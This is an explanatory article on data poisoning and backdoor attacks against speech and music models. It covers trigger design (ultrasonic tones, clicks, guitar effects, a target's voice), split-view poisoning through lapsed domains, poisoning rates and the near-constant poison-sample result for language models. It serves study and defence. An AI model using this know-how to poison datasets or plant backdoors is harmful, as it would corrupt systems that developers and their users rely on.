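# Data Poisoning Attacks on Music and Audio Models

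## What is data poisoning, and how do audio models learn from recordings?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as the poisoner wants. In audio, the model may be a speech recogniser, a classifier that sorts songs by genre, a system that clones voices, or a generator that turns a written description into music. All of these learn from recordings, often thousands of hours of them, so anyone who can change some of those recordings, or the text that goes with them, has a way to influence the model. Criminals have an interest in doing this, and so do some musicians, who want to publish songs that people can enjoy but that AI companies, which gather music from the web, cannot usefully train on.

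### Poisoning and evasion

Suppose a company trains a genre classifier on a public collection of songs. A poisoner takes a folk song, mixes in a faint click, and uploads it to the collection with the label "metal". If the poisoner uploads enough songs like this, the classifier may learn to treat the click as a sign that a song is metal. The damage happens during training, and the poisoner never needs access to the company's computers.

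In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a finished model, not its training data. For example, an attacker might record an innocent sentence, add a perturbation (a small signal, usually meant to be inaudible), and play the result to a voice assistant, whose speech recogniser transcribes it as an order to unlock the front door.

The two differ in what the attacker has to compute. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$, and $J$ for the loss, which measures how far that output lies from a given answer. An evader who wants the answer $y_t$ looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that solves

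$$\min_{\delta} J(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y_t).$$

The parameters stay fixed throughout, so an attacker with a copy of the model can adjust $\delta$ a little, look at the output, and adjust again. A poisoner has no fixed $\theta$ to work against, because the parameters come out of training on the altered data $D'$:

$$\theta(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D'} J(f(x;\theta),\, y).$$

In principle, testing a single change to the data requires training a whole model. Practical methods use shortcuts to avoid this. Most poisoners must also guess what kind of model the developer will train.

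### What the poisoner wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts data poisoning by its purpose. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, so the genre classifier would make more mistakes on all kinds of music. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail only on inputs the poisoner chose beforehand, such as one band's songs.

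A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The click in the folk song is meant as a trigger. Once the classifier has learned to associate the click with metal, the poisoner can add it to any song and get the answer "metal". Triggers need not sound suspicious, and Kapoor and colleagues mention background noise and changes of pitch or timbre. The click works only because of the poisoned training data, which distinguishes a backdoor from evasion, although both involve altering an input to a finished model. A well-made backdoor does not change the model's performance on recordings without the trigger, so a developer who tests the model on ordinary recordings will see nothing wrong.

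Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they use false labels. Each training example for a classifier consists of a recording and a label. If a folk song is labelled "metal", anyone who checks the collection by ear will quickly catch the error. Clean-label poisoning alters the recording but leaves the label correct, so the song stays under "folk" and differs from the original only by an added signal. This is harder to notice, but also harder to do, because the poisoner can't rely on a false label to teach the model a false association. Clean-label poisoning can serve any of the aims above, and Vassilev and colleagues list it among attacks on both a model's availability and the integrity of its outputs. It is also the natural choice for musicians, who want their songs to circulate under the right name.

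### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that gives the air pressure at the microphone many thousands of times a second. Some models take the waveform directly, but many start from a spectrogram. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, measures how much energy each window has at each frequency, and sets the results side by side in a picture, with time running across and frequency running up. A mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how people hear pitch.

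*MusicLDM* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an open text-to-music generator, uses clips that last 10.24 seconds at 16,000 samples a second, which makes 163,840 numbers per clip. Each window covers 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds), a new window starts every 160 samples (10 milliseconds), and the mel scale has 128 bands, so the clip becomes a grid of 1,024 time steps by 128 bands. This conversion discards some information, notably phase, the exact alignment of the waves within each window. Any part of a perturbation that exists only in the discarded information never reaches the model, which is one reason a poisoner has to know, or guess, how the developer prepares the audio.

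A classifier processes the grid much as an image classifier processes a photograph. Successive layers of a neural network respond to local patterns and then to combinations of patterns, and the last layer gives each class a probability. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. The loss is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows as $p$ falls towards 0. Training uses one batch of recordings at a time to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Each recording has a small effect on the parameters, and an attacker can design a poisoned recording to change them in a chosen way. Speech recognisers learn in the same way, except that they output a string of letters or word fragments.

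### Two kinds of music generator

Predicting the tens of thousands of samples in each second of audio takes a lot of computation, so developers compress the audio first and train the generator on the compressed form. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, trace most current systems to two designs, the language model over codec tokens and latent diffusion. They note that newer systems often combine the two, using a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to render it. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) describes latent diffusion as a dominant approach in text-to-music. However, the tutorial cites a comparison with equal data and architecture in which neither design performed better, so a poisoner has reason to consider both.

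*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) introduced MusicGen, an open model that is the standard example of a language model over tokens. MusicGen relies on a neural audio codec, EnCodec, a network that compresses audio into a short code and reconstructs it. The codec divides a recording into 50 frames a second and describes each frame by a vector. It then finds the nearest entry in a table of 2,048 vectors, subtracts that entry from the frame's vector, and finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second table, continuing through four tables in total. The four entry numbers are the frame's tokens. The first gives a rough approximation of the sound and the others refine it. This reduces thirty seconds of music, which is 960,000 numbers at 32,000 samples a second, to 6,000 tokens.

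From there the model works like a text generator, learning to predict the next tokens from those that came before. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token. MusicGen predicts one token from each table at every step, with the tables staggered by a step, so thirty seconds of music take about 1,500 steps instead of 6,000. To make new music, the model draws tokens one step after another, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. Because the codec rounds to the nearest table entries, a poisoner's perturbation that is too weak to change which entries are nearest leaves the tokens identical and has no effect on the language model's training. A faint perturbation is more likely to change a frame's later, finer tokens than its first, which carries most of the frame's energy.

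MusicGen uses T5, an existing text model, to convert the written description of a piece of music into vectors. Every layer of its language model draws on these vectors when predicting tokens. Copet and colleagues withheld the description at random in a fifth of the training cases, and in the rest the model learned from the music and its description together. A false caption would therefore directly affect what the model associates with the words in it.

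Latent diffusion starts from a different compression. In MusicLDM a variational autoencoder, again a pair of networks for compressing and reconstructing, shrinks the mel spectrogram to a block of 32,768 continuous numbers, the latent. There is no table and no rounding, so even a very small perturbation can shift the latent slightly. Training adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the latent $h_0$ in varying amounts,

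$$h_t = \alpha_t h_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of music and noise. The network receives the mixture $h_t$, the noise level $t$ and a condition $c$ that describes the music, and it has to estimate the noise. The loss is the squared error of the estimate, $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(h_t, t, c)\rVert^2$. A network that can do this at every noise level can also generate: it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until a plausible latent remains. The autoencoder turns the latent back into a mel spectrogram, and one more network, the vocoder, turns that into a waveform.

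The condition comes from CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), a model that places audio and text in one numerical space. Its audio encoder and text encoder output vectors of the same length. *Leveraging Pre-trained AudioLDM for Sound Generation* (2023) explains that a symmetric loss trains the two encoders together. The loss pulls each recording's vector towards that of its own description and away from those of other descriptions, and it pulls each description's vector towards its own recording and away from the others in the same way. After training, the similarity between two vectors measures how well a sound fits a text. Even real tracks fit their own descriptions only loosely. In the version of CLAP that Chen and colleagues retrained on 2.8 million audio-text pairs, their average similarity was only 0.325, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

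In its basic form, MusicLDM is trained with the CLAP vector of the recording itself as the condition $c$. When a user types a prompt, the text's CLAP vector replaces it. This swap works to the extent that CLAP has put matching sounds and words close together. Captions therefore influence the diffusion model only through CLAP's own training, while a perturbation in the audio can affect it through both the latent and the condition. Chen and colleagues also tested a version with a final round of training on the text vectors, which improved the sound by some of their measures and let captions influence the model directly. MusicGen's standard text encoder is T5, so it does not depend on CLAP in this way. Copet and colleagues did try CLAP as a replacement for T5, and they used it to score how well the output matched the prompt.

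A poisoner may not control the caption that a model trains on. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that music with good descriptions is scarce, and developers fill the gap with captions written by language models. If someone uploads a song with an invented description, the developer may discard that description. Commercial generators such as Suno and Udio are closed systems, so outsiders can seldom tell where their captions come from.

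### How quiet is inaudible?

A perturbation that spoils the song is of no use to a musician, and an attacker has reason to avoid it too. The common measure of its strength is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which compares the amplitude of the music with that of the added signal, both averaged over the recording as the root of the mean square:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{A_{\text{music}}}{A_{\text{added}}}.$$

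A higher figure means a quieter perturbation. At 40 dB the logarithm is 2 and the ratio is 100, so the perturbation has one hundredth of the music's amplitude, compared with one tenth at 20 dB.

The figure is a crude guide to what people hear, though, because it averages over the whole track. For example, a ten-minute track might have nine loud minutes and one that is 40 dB quieter. Steady hiss 40 dB below the loud part would give the track a respectable overall ratio of about 39.5 dB, but in the quiet minute the hiss would be as strong as the music.

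Psychoacoustic masking can make a perturbation harder to hear than steady hiss. A loud sound hides a softer one that is close to it in frequency or time. While a strong tone plays at 1,000 hertz, and for about a tenth of a second afterwards, listeners miss faint tones at nearby frequencies that they would easily hear in silence. From a spectrogram of the music, a program can estimate how strong an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before a listener notices it, and keep the perturbation below that limit. The perturbation is then stronger during a cymbal crash and almost absent in a pause. Masked sound still changes the numbers in the waveform, and possibly those in the spectrogram or the latent, so a signal that people cannot hear may still affect a model. Researchers first used this kind of masking in audio for evasion; Kapoor and colleagues cite Qin and co-workers, who hid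 their perturbations from listeners while attacking speech recognisers.

### Attackers and musicians

An attacker may add the signal to make the model fail or respond to a trigger. A musician usually wants only to prevent a company from gaining anything by training on these particular songs, or to prevent a generator from learning to imitate them. A perturbation can therefore work for the musician even if the model performs about as well as before on everything else.

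The word "defence" can be ambiguous in this field. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that alter data so that models learn little from it, such as error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss in advance. The survey compares the effect of these methods to that of availability poisoning but distinguishes them by intent, and calls them a defence because the owner is defending the data. But developers also defend their models against poisoned data, so "breaking the defence" could refer to either side. The word is better kept for measures that a model developer uses to prevent, detect or repair poisoning. A signal that a rights holder adds to hinder training, imitation or cloning is a protective perturbation.

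Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same techniques could serve anti-competitive or malicious purposes. A developer whose filter catches an odd signal in a song can't tell from the signal alone whether a saboteur or the singer put it there.

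## How could poisoned recordings reach a training set, and how many would be needed?

A poisoned song, whether made by a saboteur or by the singer, has no effect until a developer downloads it and trains on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe that a large literature on poisoning assumes the attacker can change the training data, and they ask whether an attacker actually could. This is hard to answer for music because companies seldom disclose what they train on, but two pieces of reporting in the summer of 2026 gave outsiders more information.

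### What developers collect

In July 2026, 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* described source code that a hacker had taken from Suno. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024 and includes instructions for scraping (automatically downloading) songs from YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer, the lyrics site Genius, and music and sound libraries such as Pond5, Jamendo and Freesound. One file counts 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. Another lists 113,879 hours of audio under the name "youtube_music", 152,162 under "ytm_tagged", 62,117 from Pond5, and smaller amounts down to 410 from Freesound and 103 from a set of lyrics and scores. If the listed sets don't overlap, they total about 382,000 hours. If the clip count and the 113,879 hours refer to the same files, the average clip lasts about 3.4 minutes, which suggests whole songs.

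The code shows what Suno's engineers collected, or meant to collect, but not which files went into which model. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* reports that Suno's spokesperson called the code outdated and no longer in use. But Suno said in a court filing that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, amounting to tens of millions of recordings. Universal and Sony, which are suing Suno, say they have identified 61,026 of their works in that data through audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording by its sound. This is stronger evidence about particular songs than a list of sources, though it comes from one side of a lawsuit.

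A month earlier, The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* had described four datasets of songs that AI developers share with one another. One has 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. CultureMap, an Austin news site, puts the total at more than 20 million songs. Three of the datasets contain only links to YouTube or Spotify, and developers use automatic tools to download the recordings. The fourth, from the Free Music Archive, includes MP3 files.

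The Atlantic's search tool lets musicians look themselves up, but finding a song there does not prove that a particular company trained on it. Google has written about using the Free Music Archive dataset, and Stability AI has used some songs from it. The magazine could not establish who had used the other three datasets. According to Avopolis' *AI Watchdog*, it also warns users that companies may leave out some works in a dataset and that some datasets contain several copies of the same work.

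The big link lists may not matter much to leading developers. *Sleeping-DISCO 9M* (2025), which introduces a dataset of this kind, says that researchers largely ignored two earlier ones and that most serious work on large music generators relies on privately scraped or owned collections. A public list shows a poisoner exactly which recordings to tamper with, but the most important targets may never download it.

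### Ways in

The simplest method is to upload a song to a platform that developers scrape. Bulk uploading looks feasible, since Deezer says it tagged more than 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. Getting a developer to select the song is harder. LAION (2024), a German nonprofit that builds open datasets, compiled its list of 12,648,485 songs by starting with artists from national charts and genre playlists and searching outwards from artist to artist. This search would probably include an established band's catalogue but could easily miss a newcomer with a new account. The track also has to pass for ordinary music because, according to a comment in Suno's code, non-music will be filtered out. It may not have to get past a human listener, as LAION states that its researchers do not inspect individual samples.

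A poisoned recording can only affect copies downloaded after it is uploaded. If Suno still has the clips it collected in 2023 and 2024, a musician who adds a protective perturbation to those songs today does not change Suno's copies.

Attackers could also use false titles and descriptions, since bad metadata already gets into datasets by accident. DISCO-10M, an earlier list, matched YouTube videos to Spotify's song data, and LAION says that a significant number of the matches were wrong. Some developers also use what uploaders write. Télécom Paris' *Internet Archive Music Dataset* has captions that software generates from the Internet Archive's metadata and the output of models that analyse the sound. A false description could therefore end up in a caption, although the sound models may counteract it. Releasing a song under a star's name might achieve nothing at Suno, because the company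 says it doesn't use artist names as a category of training metadata. False captions can also do harm without any training, if a generator looks them up in a database while it composes.

Carlini and colleagues studied a third route, called split-view poisoning. The maintainer of a link dataset looks at each file once, when compiling the list, but anyone who downloads the dataset later gets whatever the address serves by then. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain, a stranger can buy it and put new files at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they examined. They bought several such domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

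To measure the possible damage, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, without changing the captions. They trained a model on this copy to match images with text, as CLAP matches sounds with text. The replacements made up only 0.00025% of the data, but in 60% of attempts the model assigned a chosen image to the class the attacker wanted.

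None of the datasets they measured contains audio. They mention VGGSound, a collection of video clips with sound, only as an example of a dataset whose maintainers don't distribute the files. The attack would also be harder to carry out on the big music lists, because those link to YouTube and Spotify, whose domains are unlikely to lapse. An attacker would have to make the platform serve a different recording at an existing address, perhaps by taking over an artist's account, and the platform may not allow such a replacement. Podcasts look more exposed. Suno's code drew on an index of about 420,000 podcasts, and podcasters can host episodes on their own domains, which can lapse. It is unclear whether anyone could exploit this at scale.

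The standard remedy is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if a single bit of the file changes. The downloader then discards any file whose hash doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also throws away good data, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online five years later, of which only 1.1 million had the original hash. A music platform that re-encoded its catalogue would also invalidate every hash.

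Some speech datasets, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, rely on members of the public to read sentences aloud and on other volunteers to check the recordings. A checker would probably notice a wrong transcript, but not a faint trigger in a correctly transcribed recording. There is no known test of such an attack on an open speech corpus. The nearest evidence concerns Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month and copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a moderator reverses it within the hour. Carlini and colleagues estimate that such "frontrunning" could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, leaving aside bans and limits on editing. That figure depends on Wikipedia's moderation speed and snapshot schedule, so we can infer little from it about speech datasets.

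### One per cent, or 250 files?

Audio researchers usually report the amount of poisoned data as a poisoning rate. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of language models that take speech as input, used a rate of 5% to backdoor speech recognition, with a typewriter click as the trigger. *GhostWord* (2026), another attack on speech recognisers, worked at 1%, though less often than at higher rates.

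Poisoning 1% of a laboratory dataset of 10,000 recordings takes 100 files. Poisoning 1% of the 2,013,545 YouTube Music clips in Suno's file would take about 20,000 clips, or more than 1,100 hours of music at 3.4 minutes each. A band that releases a twelve-track album, with each track counted as one clip, supplies about 0.0006%. If success depends on the poisoning rate, no single band can affect a large generator, and the attack gets harder with every song the developer adds. If it depends on the absolute number of poisoned files, a larger collection doesn't protect the model.

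For text models, the best evidence suggests that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

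The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest, yet the attack was no weaker at the lower rate.

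Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned finished models with clean data ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models later go through, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

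Why would clean data not dilute the poison? One plausible explanation starts from the inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose that $n$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned, and that $m$ clean examples happen to contain something like the trigger. The poisoning rate is $n/N$, which shrinks as the developer adds data. Among the examples with the trigger, however, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

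If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, $m$ is close to zero and the share stays close to 1 however large $N$ becomes. The model then learns almost nothing from clean data about what should follow the trigger. Even so, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the English-to-German test.

To make a generator worse at music as a whole, however, poisoned songs must outweigh clean songs on ordinary inputs, where their share is $n/N$. Twelve tracks in two million can't be expected to do that. Despite its name, the "denial of service" attack by Souly and colleagues made models write gibberish only when the trigger was present. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in audio. The backdoor was already strong at moderate poisoning ratios, while accuracy on clean recordings mostly stayed close to that of an unpoisoned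 model at ratios up to 0.6 and fell sharply only at very high ratios.

No known audio study holds the number of poisoned recordings fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. *SPBA* (2025), which studies speech classifiers, reports a number of poisoned samples instead of a rate, between 250 and 350 for each trigger. The resemblance to 250 documents is a coincidence as far as anyone can tell, because the figure doesn't show what would happen with ten or a hundred times as much clean speech.

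The text result may carry over to music, though this is less certain for triggers in the sound than for triggers in captions. MusicGen is a language model that predicts tokens, so a rare phrase in its captions would closely resemble the trigger phrase in text, provided the developer keeps the uploader's captions. A phrase yields much the same tokens wherever it appears, but a codec may encode a click differently depending on the music around it. Clicks, background noise and changes of pitch also occur in ordinary recordings, so $m$ would grow with the collection and the clean data would dilute the poison. An attacker would do better with a sound that almost never occurs in music.

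It is also unclear whether to count recordings, words or clips. GhostWord alters one word in each poisoned recording, so if every sentence has ten words, poisoning 1% of recordings changes only 0.1% of words. In music, cutting songs into clips can help the poisoner by multiplying the number of poisoned examples. If a developer uses 10.24-second clips, as MusicLDM did, an album of twelve 3.4-minute tracks becomes about 240 training examples. The album's share of the data stays the same, but the absolute number comes close to 250. It is doubtful that 240 clips from twelve songs would work as well as 240 separate recordings, since Souly and colleagues gave each of their documents different text and different gibberish.

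If a musician only wants to keep a model from learning their own songs, success depends mainly on the share of available copies of those songs that carry the perturbation, and hardly at all on the millions of songs by other people. A musician could bring that share close to 100% for a new release, but it may be close to zero for a song that has been on YouTube for ten years and that other people have re-uploaded and developers have already downloaded.

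## How are hidden triggers planted in speech and sound recognition systems?

Nearly all research on audio backdoors concerns speech. Researchers have planted triggers in models that recognise spoken commands, transcribe sentences, identify speakers or detect a speaker's mood, and occasionally in classifiers of other sounds, such as passing vehicles. Many of these models are small enough to train hundreds of times, and their outputs are easy to mark as right or wrong, so measuring how well a trigger works is much easier with them than with a music generator.

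### From a poisoned clip to a wrong command

Suppose a manufacturer trains a device on 10,000 short recordings to recognise ten spoken commands, with 1,000 recordings of each. An attacker adds the same beep to 100 recordings of words other than "open" and relabels them as "open", which gives a poisoning rate of 1%.

During training, the model has to learn the answer "open" for 100 clips in which people say other words, such as "stop" or "left". The spoken words don't help, because the model also learns from thousands of clean clips that "stop" means stop. But the beep occurs in all 100 clips and nowhere else, so the model can lower its loss by raising the probability of "open" whenever the beep is present. This has almost no effect on its answers to clean clips.

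The manufacturer then tests the model on 1,000 new, clean recordings, 100 of each word. Its accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 95% for a model trained on clean data, and nobody is likely to notice the difference. The attacker tests the model by adding the beep to the 900 recordings of words other than "open". If the model classifies 855 of them as "open", the attack success rate is 95%.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy can each mislead on their own. A broken model that outputs "open" for every clip has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 10%. A model that learned nothing from the poisoned clips would have excellent clean accuracy, but the beep would rarely make it output "open".

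Tests of a trigger should also include a control, because a loud enough beep would confuse any model, poisoned or not. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which tries to make a vehicle-sound classifier mistake trucks for cars, separates the effect of the trigger from that of the false labels by counting how many trucks the poisoned model classifies as cars with and without the trigger.

*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which uses the rhythm of speech as a trigger, writes the poisoned training set as

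$$D_p = (D \setminus D_r) \cup D_s,$$

where $D$ is the clean set, $D_r$ the recordings that the attacker removes, and $D_s$ the altered ones that replace them. This suits an attacker who can edit the dataset. Someone who can only upload recordings adds $D_s$ and removes nothing, so the manufacturer in the example would have 10,100 clips. The originals with their correct labels would still be there, but since they don't contain the beep they would do little to weaken the association.

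### Ultrasound, clicks and background noise

The simplest kind of trigger is a fixed sound mixed into the recording. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) wanted a trigger that people could not hear, so they chose a 21,000-hertz tone, just above the range of human hearing. They tested it on Speech Commands, a Google collection of single spoken words, with three small neural networks.

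Longer tones needed fewer poisoned clips. Tones of a quarter of a second or more often worked with only 20, while a 20-millisecond tone needed about 200 for near-perfect success on two of the networks. The third network, which has an attention layer, was harder to backdoor. In the 30-word version of the dataset, 80 poisoned clips made up just 0.21% of the training data. With that many, the smaller of the two vulnerable networks barely lost accuracy on clean clips, going from 87.58% to 87.47%. The larger one fell from 95.14% to 93.52% on average, though results varied widely between runs.

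Ultrasonic triggers are easy to remove. A digital recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate. The Speech Commands recordings have 16,000 samples a second, so they can't contain anything above 8,000 hertz, and Koffas and colleagues had to convert the whole dataset to 44,100 samples a second before they could add their tone. Speech recognisers normally use lower rates. MusicLDM and MusicGen do too, so proper resampling would remove the tone before either model could learn from it.

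A trigger can be an audible click, which few listeners would find suspicious. A click also covers many frequencies at once, so filtering out a single band won't remove it. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicks that worked anywhere in a recording to target up to 50 speaker identities at once, with success rates of up to 95.04%. Quieter clicks were harder to notice but less effective. Audio restoration software can remove isolated clicks, but it may not reliably distinguish them from sharp consonants or, in music, a drumstick hitting a rim.

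If the trigger is background noise, an attacker may not have to do anything to activate the backdoor. Kapoor and colleagues describe an "opportunistic" attack that uses ambient sounds as triggers, so the backdoor activates during normal use. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) review earlier work, including triggers that imitate birdsong and footsteps, and an attack in which environmental sounds changed the transcripts of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, mitigated that attack because the trigger was unrelated to speech. This defence should work best when the trigger falls in a pause, since cutting out a siren that overlaps with speech would also remove the speech.

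An everyday sound used as a trigger may set off the backdoor at the wrong time and reveal it. One remedy is to require two sounds in a fixed order. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to a beep followed by a bark. The two sounds in that order raised the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred spoken, from 11.4% to 81.9%. The rate was 14.9% with a bark alone, 11.9% with a beep alone, and 12.5% with a bark followed by a beep.

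### Changing the voice itself

An attacker can also alter the whole recording. *Going In Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes triggers added to a sample from triggers that are a quality of the sample itself. The added sounds above turn a recording $x$ into $x + \varepsilon$, with the same $\varepsilon$ every time. A stylistic trigger turns it into $S(x)$, where $S$ might raise the pitch or add an echo. The change to the waveform then differs from one recording to the next, so a developer has no fixed sound to find and subtract.

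The JingleBack attack ran spoken words through electric-guitar effects such as distortion, chorus and pitch shifting. The experiments tested six combinations of effects on the Speech Commands dataset, poisoned up to 1% of the training data, and produced 432 backdoored models. The attack success rate reached 96%, while clean performance, measured by a score that balances missed words against false alarms, fell by an average of only 0.24 percentage points. Some combinations succeeded more than half the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned, provided the poisoned clips had false labels. Only two of the six were effective when the clips kept their correct labels.

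Most of these effects are plainly audible, but the attacker mainly needs people to accept the clip as an ordinary recording of the word. Thirty listeners correctly identified 95% of the unaltered words and between 71% and 89% of the words in five of the styles. They identified only 45% in the sixth style, which combined pitch shifting, distortion and chorus. That style was one of the two that worked with correct labels. Listeners identified 86% of the words in the other, which used a volume boost, a filter and a phaser.

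In unpoisoned models, the pitch shift alone and the three-effect combination each caused errors about 70% of the time, and the volume-boost style caused errors 43% to 70% of the time, depending on the network. Most of these errors presumably didn't produce the attacker's chosen word, "yes", so they can't explain a 96% success rate. But they show that the trigger damages the recording, which an attacker may want to avoid if the system is supposed to seem normal.

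Other researchers have used timbre as the trigger, by converting recordings into another person's voice, or have used rhythm, emotional tone or the echo of a particular room. *GDBack* (2026) lists attacks that use audio compression as a trigger, and its own attack passes speech through an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others without changing their strength. A model that works from a spectrogram would only detect the delays if they were large compared with the spectrogram's time steps.

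Many of these triggers are limited in practice because an attacker who wants to shift the pitch or timbre of another person's voice has to get hold of the recording before it reaches the model. *FlowMur* (2023) divides audio backdoors into those that use a separate trigger for each recording and those that use one universal trigger. A universal trigger can be played while someone is talking.

Krčo and colleagues used the target's natural voice as the trigger. They fine-tuned Whisper to output "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench speaks, using two minutes of her real speech and eighteen minutes of cloned speech. The medium-sized Whisper model did so for 90.2% of her clips from recording sessions new to it, and for 1.7% of other people's clips. For four other actors, the success rate was between 49.9% and 67.7%. A developer can't filter out the trigger without disguising the speaker's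 voice. However, the attack was less stealthy than those figures suggest, because it raised the word error rate on FLEURS, a standard set of clean recordings, from 6.69% to 13.24%. The attacker also has to control the fine-tuning itself, so uploading recordings would not be enough.

### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

In most experiments, researchers add the trigger to a digital file and feed the file directly to the model. When the trigger is played aloud in a room, the loudspeaker, echoes, background noise, and microphone can alter or mask it before it reaches the model.

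Yun and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of a backdoor trigger played aloud. They backdoored HuBERT, a general-purpose speech encoder that developers adapt to their own tasks, so that a siren would spoil its output. An iPad played 204 speech clips to a laptop's microphone one metre away. In one version, a separate loudspeaker on the other side of the microphone played the siren at the same time.

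When the researchers fed audio files directly into the backdoored model, the siren raised its word error rate from 11.46% to 99.88%. When they played the audio through the air, the error rate rose from 16.56% to 82.74% with two loudspeakers, and to 80.71% with a single loudspeaker playing both speech and siren. The siren was about as loud as the speech, and it also raised an ordinary model's error rate from 15.30% to about 25%, but the backdoor accounts for most of the damage. Yun and colleagues also report that a dog's bark, a flute and an oboe worked nearly as well as the siren in digital tests.

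The attacker in this test downloads a published model, retrains it, and publishes the altered copy for others to use, rather than poisoning anyone's data. This gives him far more control than someone who adds a few recordings to a dataset. The test is therefore better evidence about whether a siren still works as a trigger when played in a room than about how easily poisoned data could teach a model to respond to it.

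Koffas and colleagues put a model trained on poisoned data on an Android phone and played the ultrasonic tone from a laptop and from cheap home-cinema speakers at distances of up to 1.5 metres. They could manipulate what the phone recognised, but only with an app that processed sound at 44,100 samples a second. *GDBack* mentions two more physical attacks, one with a trigger that works at any position in the recording and one that uses a room's echo.

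Krčo and colleagues only simulated bad conditions. Their backdoor's success rate fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise and to 83.5% with moderate echo. When they limited the speech to the frequencies of a telephone line, it fell to 53.2%, but results varied so much between training runs that the average is not very informative.

### Which part of the model learns the trigger?

Newer speech systems often join several models together. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025), the typewriter-click study mentioned earlier, examines where in such a system a backdoor resides. The system studied has an encoder that turns sound into vectors, a connector that converts these into a form a language model can use, and a small language model that writes the answer. The language model's own parameters stay fixed, but training can adjust its adapters,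 which are small sets of extra parameters.

The trigger was a 220-millisecond click from a typewriter, as loud on average as the speech around it, so it is audible but may be inconspicuous. The researchers attacked four tasks separately and changed the labels in every attack. When speech contained clicks, the poisoned model was supposed to transcribe it as "This is a malicious sentence.", classify the speaker as female, give the speaker's age as 25, or classify the speaker as angry, depending on the task. The poisoning rates were about 5% for transcription and gender, 8.3% for emotion, and 10% for age, for which lower rates did not work reliably.

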